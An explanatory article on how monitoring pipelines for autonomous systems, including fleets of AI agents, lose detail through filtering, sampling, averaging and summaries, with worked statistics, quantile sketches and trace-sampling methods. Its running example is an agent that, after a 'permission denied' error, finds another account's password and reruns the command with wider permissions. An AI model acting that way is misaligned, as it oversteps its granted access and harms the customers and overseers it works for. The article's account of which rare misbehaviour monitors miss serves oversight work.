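# Summaries and raw telemetry in the monitoring of autonomous systems: what each hides and reveals

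## What does a monitoring pipeline keep, and what does it discard?

Monitoring means watching a machine while it works to find out whether it works as intended. When the machine is autonomous, acting for long stretches without a person directing each step, the people responsible for it rarely see it act. They depend on telemetry, the data that a machine records or transmits about its own state and actions. A spacecraft transmits temperatures and voltages. A web service records how long each request took and whether it succeeded. An AI agent, a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, leaves a log of what it read, wrote and did.

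The monitoring pipeline is the chain of software between the machine and its supervisors. It measures, stores, thins out and condenses the telemetry until a person can take it in. Almost every stage passes on less than it received. Some of the lost detail can be recovered because an earlier stage still holds the fuller data, but the rest is lost permanently.

As a running example, suppose a company operates a fleet of AI agents that fix problems on its customers' servers, and that the fleet makes 10,000 runs a day. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the end. It consists of events, which are single recorded occurrences such as a tool call or a reading of the computer's memory use. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the instructions, the tool calls, the tools' outputs and, where available, the model's written reasoning. In *SWE-chat* (2026),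 a collection of programmers' real sessions with coding agents, the transcripts also contain file paths and shell commands. Web service engineers use the term "trace" for the linked record of every step in handling one request or task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms, though a web service's trace usually contains timings and status codes and little text.

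### How much is there to read?

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared agents on nine benchmarks and logged 21,730 runs totalling 2.5 billion tokens. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) That is about 115,000 tokens a run, or roughly 1.15 billion tokens a day for the fleet.

At an assumed four bytes per token, one day's transcripts come to 4.6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Reading them would take about 57,500 hours, assuming three-quarters of an English word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The company would need about 7,200 people reading for eight hours a day.

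The estimate may well be too high for runs of this kind. Agent software often sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so a count of tokens in model calls can include the same text many times. But even if nine-tenths of the tokens were repeats, the job would still occupy about 720 people, and 250 words a minute is fast for reading code and error messages. Longer runs would raise the estimate. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a run in which an agent carried out a machine-learning research project and delegated work in 79 deployments of sub-agents, each of which takes on one piece of the job. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the delegated work. Reading it all at the same assumed speed would take 650 hours, or about four months of working days.

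### From sensor to stored record

In one incident, an agent in the fleet runs a command on a customer's server early in the afternoon. The command takes 41 seconds instead of the usual two and ends in a "permission denied" error. The agent then finds the password of a second account with wider permissions, runs the command again from that account, and finishes the task. A supervisor would probably want to know about this.

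The first loss comes at measurement, before anything is stored, because somebody has to choose what to measure. This pipeline times tool calls, so the 41 seconds exist as a number, but it doesn't record which account the agent was using, so that fact exists only in the text of the transcript, if anywhere. For quantities that change continuously, the loss also depends on how often the pipeline takes a reading. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring tool, reads its targets once a minute by default. If an agent's program fills the computer's memory, crashes and restarts within 40 seconds, the readings on either side can both look normal, and no later stage can recover what happened between them. A running count of restarts would still show the crash, if the pipeline kept one.

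This is why "raw" is a relative word. The raw record is the least processed data available, but the choice of sensors, recording rate and format has already shaped it. Earth scientists have had to define these terms precisely because many people handle satellite data. NASA sorts its data products into levels from 0 to 4, where level 0 is unprocessed instrument data at full resolution and level 4 is the output of models and analyses. Even at level 0, processing has removed communications artifacts such as duplicate data. *Processing Levels*, from CEOS, the international committee that coordinates Earth-observing satellites, therefore reserves "raw data" for the serial stream as it arrives from the satellite. The distinction hardly matters to a climate scientist, but an engineer diagnosing a faulty radio link might want the duplicates that level 0 leaves out.

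Even a complete transcript doesn't fully record what happened. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

Next, the software encodes the measurement in a stored format, which can mean rounding it, converting its units or replacing it with a label. Whether anyone can recover the original measurement depends on the encoding. TERRA-REF's *Data Product Levels*, written for an agricultural sensing project, describes both cases. Level 1a data include their calibration figures as an annotation, and a user can recover the level 0 data in full. At level 1b the software has converted the readings into sensor units, and the user can no longer recover the level 0 data in full.

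For AI agents, the encoding stage may already discard most of what matters. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a common format for recording what AI software does, recommends storing the name of each tool an agent uses, but not the call's arguments or results unless the operator opts in. Under those defaults, the company's telemetry would show that the agent used its command-line tool twice and got an error the first time, but not the command or the account. AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records inputs and outputs by default. Two companies could therefore run identical agents and hold very different "raw" records of them.

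*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes a worse case in software for training agents. When the code that scores a run crashes, a library called Verifiers records a score of zero. Another library, TRL, treats a missing score as missing. If a crash and a bad answer both score zero, nobody can tell from the scores alone which one occurred.

### Filters, samples, aggregates and written summaries

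The next four operations all make the data smaller, but they fail in different ways. Suppose ten of the day's 10,000 runs involve a borrowed account like the one above.

A filter is a rule that drops, replaces or sets aside some events and passes the rest. Suppose the company keeps only events that end in an error. The filter passes the "permission denied" message but drops the second command, because it succeeded. In the remaining record, it looks as if the agent stopped when it was denied permission. The loss is permanent if the filter deletes events, but not if it sets them aside.

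Filters also depend on someone correctly guessing what the interesting events look like. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched transcripts of a cybersecurity test for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find out how often a model had refused to carry out steps. The search turned up a few cases, but when they read transcripts, they found clear refusals that used none of these words. They had also removed every empty or incomplete run before searching. That was reasonable for their question, but anyone who later used the filtered data to study crashes would find few or none.

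Such removals are often not reported. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. In 31 of the entries they examined, the code dropped failures without showing a count.

Sampling means keeping only a fraction of events, chosen at random or by a rule. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* distinguishes it from filtering on the grounds that a sample is representative of the whole and a filter's output is not. If a random 1% of runs contains three failures, the whole day probably contained a few hundred, and a statistician can calculate how uncertain that estimate is. A filter's output doesn't support the same inference. *Sampling* also calls aggregates unrepresentative, which seems less fair, since an average includes every event. The unit of sampling matters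 too. A common method selects, for instance, 5% of traces and keeps each one whole, so the company would get some complete runs rather than scattered steps from all of them.

According to the same page, a sample of 1% or less can represent the rest very accurately in high-volume systems. That is true of common behaviour, but a random 1% of the fleet's runs is only 100 transcripts, and on about nine days in ten it will include none of the ten runs with a borrowed account. The alternative is a trigger, an automatic rule that selects which events to keep in full as they happen.

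An aggregate is one number computed from many events, such as a mean, a count, a maximum or a percentile. (If the 99th percentile of tool-call times is 12 seconds, 99% of calls took less than that.) The slow command barely changes the day's average because it is averaged with every other call, and its duration cannot be recovered from that average. AWS's *GetMetricStatistics*, which documents Amazon's monitoring service CloudWatch, describes a similar limit. If a customer sends only the count, sum, minimum and maximum, CloudWatch generally cannot compute percentiles afterwards, because it needs the individual data points.

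Aggregation also continues long after the event. CloudWatch holds one-minute data for 15 days, then merges it into five-minute points, and after 63 days into hourly ones. AWS deletes the data after 455 days. An investigator who starts work ten weeks after an incident can still find the highest value in the hour, but not the minute it occurred.

Many products both filter and aggregate data, which makes the loss harder to see. The Climate Data Guide's *NASA Satellite Product Levels* describes one instrument's level 3 data as averages "screened for bad data points". Someone who sees only the averages can't tell how many points the screening removed or whether they were really bad.

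A summary, broadly, is any shorter account that replaces the raw record for its reader, whether in numbers, a status signal or text. A written summary differs from the other three operations because it rewrites. For the fleet it might read: "Agents met occasional permission errors and resolved them." This is accurate and would reassure most readers. A written summary can also state something that no event supports, which cannot happen when a pipeline only keeps or drops events. The source of the wording also matters. Transect, the software that Pilditch and colleagues built to label long runs, classifies each sub-agent by the instructions it received, which they warn may differ from what it did. They therefore link every label to the transcript steps behind it. A reader who follows the link can recover what the label left out, as long as the company keeps the transcript.

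### Alarm and display

An alarm compares a number with a limit and reduces it to yes or no. If the company's rule is to call an engineer when the average tool call takes longer than ten seconds, the 41-second command goes unnoticed. If a routine update slows every call for a few minutes, the engineer gets a false alarm, which is an alarm raised by behaviour that turns out to be normal or harmless. An anomaly is behaviour that departs from what is normal or intended, whether or not anyone has described it beforehand. It need not set off an alarm, as the borrowed account shows.

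Displaying the data is the last step that removes detail. CloudWatch returns at most 1,440 data points per request, which is one for each minute of a day. If a single request covers a whole month, each point on the chart therefore represents half an hour or more. This loss is the mildest because the viewer can zoom in for more detail as long as the finer data is still stored.

### Why reduce the data at all?

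Sometimes the connection can't carry all the data, as with a spacecraft's radio link. AI SDK's makers list data transfer and performance among the reasons to turn recording off. Storage also costs money. The fleet's text is small for a modern disk, but OpenTelemetry notes that a single message to or from a model may exceed the size limits of the systems that receive telemetry.

Privacy is also a reason to discard the full text. The agents' transcripts would contain customers' files and perhaps their passwords, and the staff who keep the servers running have no general right to read them. OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default, citing storage cost, regulation and the need for separate access rules. For systems in live use with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends that the operator store the full text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put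 only a reference to it in the telemetry.

Reviewers' attention seems to be the fleet's tightest limit, given the figure of 7,200 readers. Disks get cheaper, but Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the volume of transcripts, so a company that stored everything would still have to choose what to look at.

Discarding data makes some questions unanswerable, and these tend to be questions nobody had thought of when the pipeline was built. Masters and colleagues argue that this is normal in research on agents, because people notice a behaviour worth studying only after they have watched systems fail, and by then the records that could have settled the matter have been reduced to scores. Repeating the runs is expensive, and the models and tools may have changed. Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish the records with a "drops manifest",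 a list of the fields and runs that each score left out. If the records are gone, readers can at least use the list to see which questions they cannot answer from the score.

How much this matters depends on the type of failure. An engineer can anticipate some failures, such as a full disk, a tool that stops responding, or a run that hits its token limit, then write an alarm for each and discard much of the rest of the data. *Live Your Best Life With Structured Events*, a blog essay on software operations, reserves the word "monitoring" for watching for known failures and uses "observability" for the ability to ask new questions about a system without first changing its code. Honeycomb likewise says that preset measures and thresholds fall short when a system surprises its operators. Honeycomb sells a product for that situation, so it has an interest in the claim, but the logic holds because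 nobody can set a threshold for a failure they haven't imagined. The company can write an alarm for borrowed accounts only after it discovers the first one.

Dubois and colleagues mention a case from AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents go along with harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages contained a file path with a folder named "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. They could find this because the logs held the full text of the messages. A pipeline that stored only the type of each error would have discarded the file path.

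## Why can an average look normal while one run in a thousand fails?

In the example fleet, ten of the day's 10,000 runs involve a borrowed account. Suppose the company's software scores every run for how unusual it looks, scaled so that healthy runs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of healthy runs score between −1 and 1. The ten failing runs have the same spread around a mean of 5, so a typical one scores far above the usual healthy range. But the supervisor sees only the day's mean score.

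### Ten failures, or a small drift in every run

The ten failed runs add about 50 points to the day's total, which raises the mean over 10,000 runs by 0.005. But the mean also varies by chance from day to day. The typical size of that variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here it is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the failures shift the mean by half its usual daily variation. Even with no failures, the mean would be more than 0.005 above its expected value on about 31% of days.

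Counting the runs that score above 4 works much better. About 3 healthy runs in 100,000 score that high, so the company should expect 0.3 a day by chance. About 84% of failing runs score above 4, because 4 is one standard deviation below their mean, so ten failures would add about 8 to the count. An alarm set to go off at three such runs would do so on about one healthy day in 240 and would almost never miss the ten failures.

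Now suppose that nothing fails, but a software update adds 0.05 to every run's score. The mean rises by 0.05, or five standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. The expected number of runs scoring above 4 rises only from 0.32 to 0.39 a day. The company would need about four years of daily counts to get evidence as strong as one day's mean provides.

| Aggregate | Healthy day (typical chance variation) | Ten failing runs | Every run drifts by 0.05 |
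|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 (±0.01) | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 1 (±0.007) | 1.012 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 (±0.04) | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| Expected runs above 4 | 0.3 | 8.7 | 0.4 |

Dashboards often show the 99th percentile, which barely changes under either fault here. On a healthy day about 100 runs lie above it, and ten more shift it by only about ten places in the ranking. The 99.9th percentile would rise from 3.09 to about 3.72, nearly seven standard errors. So the share of runs above the chosen percentile has to be about as small as the share that fail, which the engineer may not know in advance.

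The count has weaknesses too. Choosing a useful threshold requires some idea of where failures score. If the failing runs averaged 2 instead of 5, only about 0.2 of the ten would exceed 4 on average. The expected 0.3 also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution far into the tail, where real data often don't. Under a distribution with heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation), about 18 healthy runs a day would score above 4, and an extra eight from failures would be hard to notice. Past days' counts are therefore a safer baseline than a formula.

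Response times are often heavy-tailed, so a few slow requests can raise the mean a lot. Brown, writing for the database company ClickHouse in 2026, gives an example in which 12 slow requests out of 1,000 push the mean to 80 milliseconds (ms), while the median stays at 52 ms and the 99th percentile is 2,400 ms. With only nine slow requests, the 99th percentile would have been an ordinary response time.

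A mean can be a poor basis for alerts even when the worst cases shift it. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, describes how the company once judged its Bigtable database by mean performance. The slowest 5% of requests drove that mean and set off so many alerts that engineers often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily switched its target to the 75th percentile, which gave engineers time to repair the underlying faults. Because that target ignores the slowest quarter of requests, it is a poor permanent choice for detecting rare failures.

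### Dilution over time

The same arithmetic applies to one machine over time. Suppose a server's processor runs at 20% load for fifteen minutes, except for one second at 100%. The average is (899 × 20 + 100)/900, or 20.09%. Over one minute, the same second would give an average of 21.3%, and over an hour, 20.02%. The spike raises the average by its extra height multiplied by its duration and divided by the length of the window, so a longer window always makes the increase smaller.

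Requests that arrive during a saturated second have to wait. Google warns that processor load measured over a minute won't reveal even fairly long spikes that cause slow responses. Sending every second's reading to a central store would reveal them, but it may be very expensive. Google's compromise is for each machine to read its own load every second and add one to a counter for the matching range, such as 20–25% or 95–100%. The machine sends only the counters, once a minute. In the example, one minute's counters would show 59 seconds near 20% and one second in the top range. They wouldn't show which second that was or, if a minute had ten busy seconds, whether those seconds were consecutive.

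### Why nobody can average percentiles

Large services run on many machines, so someone has to combine the machines' figures. Suppose one server handles 1,000 requests at 100 ms each and another handles 5 at 2,000 ms each. Their 99th percentiles are 100 and 2,000 ms, which average 1,050 ms. But among all 1,005 requests, the 99th percentile is the 995th fastest, which took 100 ms. The average is more than ten times too high because it gives five requests as much weight as a thousand.

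Averaging can also give a figure that is too low. In a two-server example from Brown, it gives 550 ms, while the true figure for all requests together is 1,000 ms.

Weighting each server by its traffic brings the answer down to 109 ms in the first example, but it doesn't work in general. For example, two servers might each handle 1,000 requests. Every request on the first takes 100 ms. On the second, 15 take 2,000 ms and the rest take 100 ms. The two 99th percentiles are again 100 and 2,000 ms, but only 0.75% of all requests are slow, so the combined 99th percentile is 100 ms. If the second server has 30 slow requests instead, its own 99th percentile is still 2,000 ms, but now 1.5% of all requests are slow and the combined figure is 2,000 ms. The per-server percentiles and request counts are the same in both cases, but the correct answers differ by a factor of 20, so no formula can calculate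 the combined percentile from those inputs alone.

Monitoring products have nevertheless done this routinely. According to the 2018 essay *We can do better than percentile latencies*, most vendors computed percentiles on each machine to save storage and processing, so the central system received only the mean, minimum, maximum and a few percentiles, without the individual values. Brave New Geek's *Everything You Know About Latency Is Wrong* makes the same complaint about charts labelled as averages of the 95th percentile.

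The server with five requests also has a problem with its 99th percentile, which is simply its slowest request. IBM advises its customers that the 99th percentile is effectively meaningless below five requests per second, but that cut-off seems to depend on the window. At that rate, a one-minute window has only 300 requests, with three above the 99th percentile, while a one-hour window has 18,000, which is plenty.

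### How a 1% slow rate becomes 63%

Statistics for individual servers can also hide trouble when one request depends on many servers. A search engine may query many servers at once to answer one request, and it has to wait for the slowest. Suppose each server is fast 99% of the time and slow 1% of the time, independently of the others. If a request needs two servers, both are fast with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. If it needs 100, all of them are fast with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of requests are slow.

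In this example, every server's chart shows a normal-looking 99% and no server is faulty, yet most users wait. Much rarer delays can also slow many requests when each request needs more servers. If one response in 10,000 is slow and a request needs 2,000 servers, about 18% of requests are slow.

Google remarks that when a page depends on "several" services, one service's 99th percentile can easily become the page's median. This is fair if the page calls each service many times. With independent delays, pages would have to make about 69 calls each before half of them were slow, and with ten calls just under 10% would be. If all 100 servers slow down at the same moments, for instance because they share an overloaded network, only 1% of requests are slow, compared with 63% if the delays are independent. Charts of each server look the same in both cases, but a record organised by request shows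 the difference.

AI agents take their steps one after another, but the chance of at least one failure grows in the same way. If one command in a thousand fails and a run contains 100 commands, about 9.5% of runs will have at least one failure.

### Sufficient statistics

In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), the statistician R. A. Fisher described the purpose of statistics as "the reduction of data", by which he meant replacing more figures than the mind can take in with a few that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. He called a summary, or statistic, sufficient for an unknown quantity if nothing else calculated from the same sample adds information about it.

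For example, suppose a coin has an unknown bias and someone tosses it 100 times. The number of heads is sufficient for the bias, so anyone who knows that 63 tosses came up heads learns nothing more about the bias from the order of the tosses. But this assumes the tosses are independent and the bias is constant. If the coin might have been swapped halfway through, the order matters a lot.

*Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the sample mean as a sufficient statistic for the centre of a normal distribution with fixed spread. So if the only thing that can go wrong in a fleet is that every run drifts by the same amount, the company can keep the mean score and delete the individual scores without losing any evidence of drift. If a few runs can fail while the rest stay healthy, the mean is no longer sufficient. If the company assumes only that the runs are independent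 and follow the same distribution, the sufficient statistic in the notes is the full list of scores sorted by size, so the company can discard only the order in which the scores arrived.

When comparing just two explanations, the sufficient statistic is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one explanation than under the other. In a test for drift, a run with score *x* contributes a factor of e^(0.05*x* − 0.00125). Multiplying the factors for all runs adds their exponents, so the result depends only on the total of the scores, and therefore on the mean. In a test for whether one run in a thousand fails with a mean score of 5, the factor is 0.999 + 0.001 × e^(5*x* − 12.5). That is 0.999 for a score of 0 and 1.01 for a score of 3, but 2.8 for a score of 4 and about 269 for a score of 5. Almost all the evidence is therefore in the few highest scores,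 so counting the scores above 4 works as a crude substitute for the ratio.

### What later analysis cannot recover

Suppose half of all days are healthy and half contain the ten failures, and an analyst must classify a given day as one or the other. The best possible rule using only the mean is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The best rule using only the count above 4 is right more than 99% of the time. If the fault is the drift of 0.05 instead, accuracy is 99% with the mean and 53% with the count.

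Once averaging has removed information about a fault, no software can recover it from the mean alone. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that Xie's lecture slides, *Data-processing, Fano*, summarize as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The theorem applies when a fault affects the raw record and a pipeline computes a summary from that record alone. It states that the summary's mutual information with the fault, which measures how much knowing the summary reduces uncertainty about the fault, can equal the raw record's but never exceed it.

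Because the summary is computed entirely from the raw record, the two together contain the same information about the fault as the record alone. That information equals what the summary contains plus whatever the record adds for someone who already knows the summary. The added amount can't be negative, so the summary can't contain more information about the fault than the record. If the added amount is zero, the summary is a sufficient statistic.

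An even simpler version of the argument needs no probabilities. If two raw records produce the same summary, nobody who receives only the summary can tell them apart, because every later calculation starts from the same input. If ten of a day's 10,000 runs each score 5 points too high, the mean is the same as if all 10,000 scored 0.005 too high. Fisher also named the set of all samples that give identical values for a set of statistics, calling it an "isostatistical region". Engineers can test a dashboard before relying on it by trying to construct a disastrous day that would produce exactly the same numbers as a good one. If they succeed, they know which aggregate to add.

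The inequality covers only information that comes through the chain, though, so a second source can still help. Xie gives the example of two independent coin tosses. Knowing the result of one doesn't help anyone guess the other, but someone who also knows the total number of heads can work it out. Similarly, the company's telemetry might show an ordinary command at 1:05 p.m., and the customer's login records might show an ordinary login to the second account in the same minute. Only someone with both records could suspect a borrowed account.

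The theorem also leaves out the effort of reading, because it compares what an ideal analyst could extract from the record and from the summary. The fleet's supervisors don't have 57,500 hours a day to read. They can easily learn more from a good summary, such as a pattern spread across thousands of runs, than from a raw record they never open.

### Sketches that preserve the tail

A quantile sketch is a small data structure that summarizes a long list of numbers and gives approximate percentiles. (A quantile is a percentile written as a fraction.) Sketches fix the problem with averaging because they are mergeable, which means two machines can each build one and a central system can combine them into a sketch of all the data.

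DDSketch, which the monitoring company Datadog developed, is a histogram whose buckets are sized to limit relative error. An engineer picks a permitted error α, such as 1%. The software computes γ = (1 + α)/(1 − α), about 1.02, and makes the top edge of each bucket γ times its bottom edge, so buckets are narrow for short times and wide for long ones. For each new value, the software adds one to the matching bucket's counter and discards the value. To find the 99th percentile, it adds up the counters from the lowest bucket until it has passed 99% of the values. If the top edge of the bucket where it stops is *t*, it reports 2*t*/(γ + 1), which has a relative error of at most α for any value in that bucket.

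Of the two servers, the first has a sketch that counts 1,000 requests in a bucket around 100 ms, and the second has one that counts 5 requests in a bucket from about 1,999 to 2,039 ms. Both sketches have the same bucket edges, so the central system merges them by adding the counts. The merged sketch gives a 99th percentile of 100.5 ms, compared with a true value of 100 ms. Its 99.9th percentile is about 2,019 ms, so the five slow requests remain visible.

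An error guarantee in milliseconds is useful because many older sketches guarantee only the rank, meaning a value's place in the sorted list. Masson, Rim and Lee (2019), in *DDSketch*, show the difference with two million web requests. A sketch with a rank error of half a percentage point may return any value between the 98.5th and 99.5th percentiles as its estimate of the 99th, which in their data means anything from 2 to 20 seconds. By contrast, they report that a DDSketch with 2,048 buckets and a relative error of at most 1% (α = 1%) can handle times from 80 microseconds to a year.

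Ordinary histograms work the same way but with coarser buckets. Google suggests response-time buckets whose edges grow by a factor of about three, which corresponds to an error of 50% by the DDSketch formula. An open-ended top bucket is worse, because a histogram whose last bucket is "over 1 second" doesn't record whether the requests in it took two seconds or sixty. Some tools then report the bucket's lower edge, so the 99th percentile can come out below the mean. *Why My P99 < Average*, from Asserts, reports this happening in Prometheus and traces it to a limitation of the function that estimates percentiles from histograms.

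When a DDSketch reaches its limit on the number of buckets, it combines the lowest ones, and percentiles that fall there lose their accuracy guarantee. This is sensible if all the problems are in slow requests, but Google points out that failed requests can be very fast, for instance when a server returns an error immediately because it has lost its database connection. Cormode, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Theory meets Practice at the Median*, also caution that merging DDSketches may produce estimates outside the stated accuracy, presumably because a merged sketch can exceed its bucket limit. That should rarely happen with 2,048 buckets and ordinary response times.

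The t-digest, described in *Computing Extremely Accurate Quantiles Using t-Digests* (2019), groups nearby values into clusters and keeps only each cluster's mean and size. In settings designed for tails, clusters must be small near the extremes but can be large in the middle, so the summary keeps more detail where rare events are. It has no worst-case accuracy guarantee. Cormode and colleagues constructed inputs that make its error almost arbitrarily large, and found that it can also fail on random samples from some extremely uneven distributions. Those inputs mix extremely small and extremely large numbers. On data typical of practical use, the t-digest was more accurate than ReqSketch, a rival method.

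ReqSketch does have a guarantee, but it concerns rank and holds only with high probability. The permitted error shrinks towards the tail. Among a million requests, 1,000 are slower than the 99.9th percentile, and an error of 1% of that is ten places. An error of 1% of all requests would be 10,000 places, and the sketch could then return anything from the 98.9th percentile to the maximum. Domes and Veselý (2026), in *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability*, propose a successor that needs less memory in theory. In their early tests, it had about half of ReqSketch's error when they built the sketches by merging. They note, however, that many practitioners use the t-digest. For a fleet whose supervisors mostly worry about events they haven't seen before, a guarantee that holds for unusual data seems worth losing some accuracy on ordinary data.

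No sketch records which event produced a value. If eight commands took more than 30 seconds, the sketch is the same whether they belonged to one customer or eight, and whether they ran within one minute or across the whole day. In the fleet's sketch of tool-call times, the 41-second command appears only as a count of one in a bucket from about 40.5 to 41.3 seconds, with no record of its run or account. The sketch also can't reveal a borrowed account whose commands finish in the usual two seconds.

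## Which events should be kept in full when not everything can be?

To find out which account ran the 41-second command, someone needs the full record of that run. If a company can store or read only some records in full, the simplest choice is a random sample.

### How likely is a random sample to include a rare failure?

Suppose software keeps each event independently with probability *p*, and a fault occurs *k* times. The chance of missing every occurrence is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

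If a fault affects 20 requests a day and the software keeps one request in 1,024, the chance of keeping at least one affected request on a given day is 1.9%, so engineers would get an example about once every 52 days. In the example fleet, the software would have to keep about 26% of all runs to have a 95% chance of keeping at least one of the day's ten borrowed-account runs.

By the same formula, if one run in 10,000 fails, a reviewer has to read about 30,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The fleet takes three days to produce that many runs.

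A reviewer who reads *n* runs and finds no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *q*)^*n*, or about e^(−*qn*) when *q* is small. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when *qn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies to a self-driving fleet with no fatal crashes. After 100 transcripts without a failure, the limit is 3%, or 300 of the day's 10,000 runs. That is 30 times the number of borrowed accounts in the example, so finding no failures in 100 transcripts is weak evidence that the fleet is safe.

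The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the limit becomes 6/*n*. The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, so runs from before a model change may not count.

### Deciding at the start of a request

In head sampling, software decides as soon as a request arrives whether to record it. The decision travels with the request, so either every machine that handles the request records its part or none does. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google did this for services in which one web search could involve thousands of machines.

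Google sampled requests because tracing slowed the service down. When Dapper traced every request in a web search cluster, average response time rose by 16.3%. When it traced one request in 16, the change was within measurement error, and the first production version traced one in 1,024. Google's clusters still produced more than a terabyte of sampled traces a day, so a second round of sampling discarded some before storage. For each trace, the software calculated a number between 0 and 1 from the trace's ID and kept the trace if the number was below a threshold. All parts of a trace had the same ID, so the software kept or discarded them together.

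Sigelman and colleagues argue that low sampling rates do little harm in busy services, because a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. This is right if the pattern occurs often enough. At a sampling rate of one in 1,024, it has to occur about 3,070 times for a 95% chance of at least one trace, and 1,000 occurrences give only a 62% chance. Google's engineers did learn about rare slowness from sampled traces, finding that most of the slow searches in them had run into network trouble. But they also found that low sampling rates could miss important events in quieter services, so they were moving to a system that aims for a fixed number of traces per unit of time and samples quiet services at a higher rate.

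Head sampling can miss failures because it chooses which requests to trace before anyone can know which will fail. Google's error reports included a trace ID only if the error happened during a sampled request. At a sampling rate of one in 1,024, nearly every report would have come without a trace. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, note that some production systems sample as little as 0.001% of requests. At that rate, a fault that occurs 20 times a day would produce one trace about every 14 years.

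### Deciding after the request ends

With tail sampling, the software receives most or all of a trace before deciding whether to keep it. In OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), every machine sends its spans, which are records of single steps, to a collector. The collector groups the spans by trace ID, waits 30 seconds by default, and then applies the operator's rules. The rules might keep every trace that contains an error, every trace longer than five seconds, and a random 1% of the rest.

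For the fleet, a rule that keeps the full trace of any run with an error would save the borrowed-account run, including the second command, which the errors-only filter lost. But it would miss an agent that went straight to the second account and never got an error.

The 30-second wait is also a poor fit for AI agents. According to Grafana Labs' *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*, which documents a tool built on the same processor, the wait starts at the trace's first span. Tracing software normally sends a span when its step ends, so the collector would decide whether to keep the run before the 41-second command finished. Spans that arrive later get the same decision for as long as the collector stores it. The collector holds 50,000 traces by default, or five days of the fleet's runs, so in effect the first half-minute of each run would determine whether any of it is kept. If the collector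 also handled 1,000 web requests a second, it would discard each decision within about a minute. It would then treat late spans as a new trace, and a long run could be only partly saved.

This is easy to fix for the fleet. If the collector waited an hour, it would hold about 420 runs at a time, or roughly 190 megabytes including their full text. For a large web service, waiting takes far more computing resources, because every machine has to record and send everything, including the traces that the collector will discard. OpenTelemetry warns that tail sampling can require dozens or even hundreds of machines. If the collector runs out of room, it drops the oldest traces before applying any rule to them.

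### Recording everything, but saving it only after a symptom

Zhang and colleagues built Hindsight to get the selectivity of tail sampling without sending everything over the network. They call the method retroactive sampling and compare it to a car's dashboard camera, which saves its recent footage after a jolt. It works as follows:

1. Each machine writes detailed trace data for every request into its own memory and sends none of it.
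2. As a request moves between machines, each one notes the address of the machine before it.
3. If the application detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger with the request's trace ID.
4. A coordinating program follows the addresses from machine to machine, and each machine sends in its part of the trace.
5. If no trigger fires, newer data eventually overwrites the old.

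Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated application with 93 services, modelled on records from the Chinese company Alibaba. They marked a random 1% of requests as rare cases and counted the complete traces each method saved for them.

| Method | Rare cases saved complete | Loss of peak throughput | Highest network use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | about 1% | almost none | 1.4 MB/s |
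| Tail sampling | about 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

Under load, tail sampling lost parts of many traces because the machines sent more data than the collector could take. At peak load, 98.8% of the traces it captured were incomplete, and it saved fewer complete traces of rare cases than head sampling did. This is a serious weakness because overload is often what engineers want to investigate.

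Hindsight's 99–100% measures only how reliably it retrieves a trace once a problem has been detected, because the test software chose the rare cases itself and fired a trigger for each one. The figure doesn't measure how many problems go undetected.

In another test, closer to a real investigation, they sent a burst of ten resource-intensive requests to a file system, which made the requests behind them wait. Whenever a request waited unusually long, the trigger saved it and the ten requests before it. This caught all ten resource-intensive requests, even though the long waits occurred in the requests queued behind them. It also caught some delays that the researchers hadn't planned, which came from the software's routine clean-up of memory. So a trigger for a general symptom can catch a cause that nobody predicted.

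Hindsight cannot save data about a failure that has no symptom the application can detect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of brief network congestion, which Hindsight misses unless the congestion slows the application enough to fire a trigger. A hardware crash also destroys the data in the crashed machine's memory.

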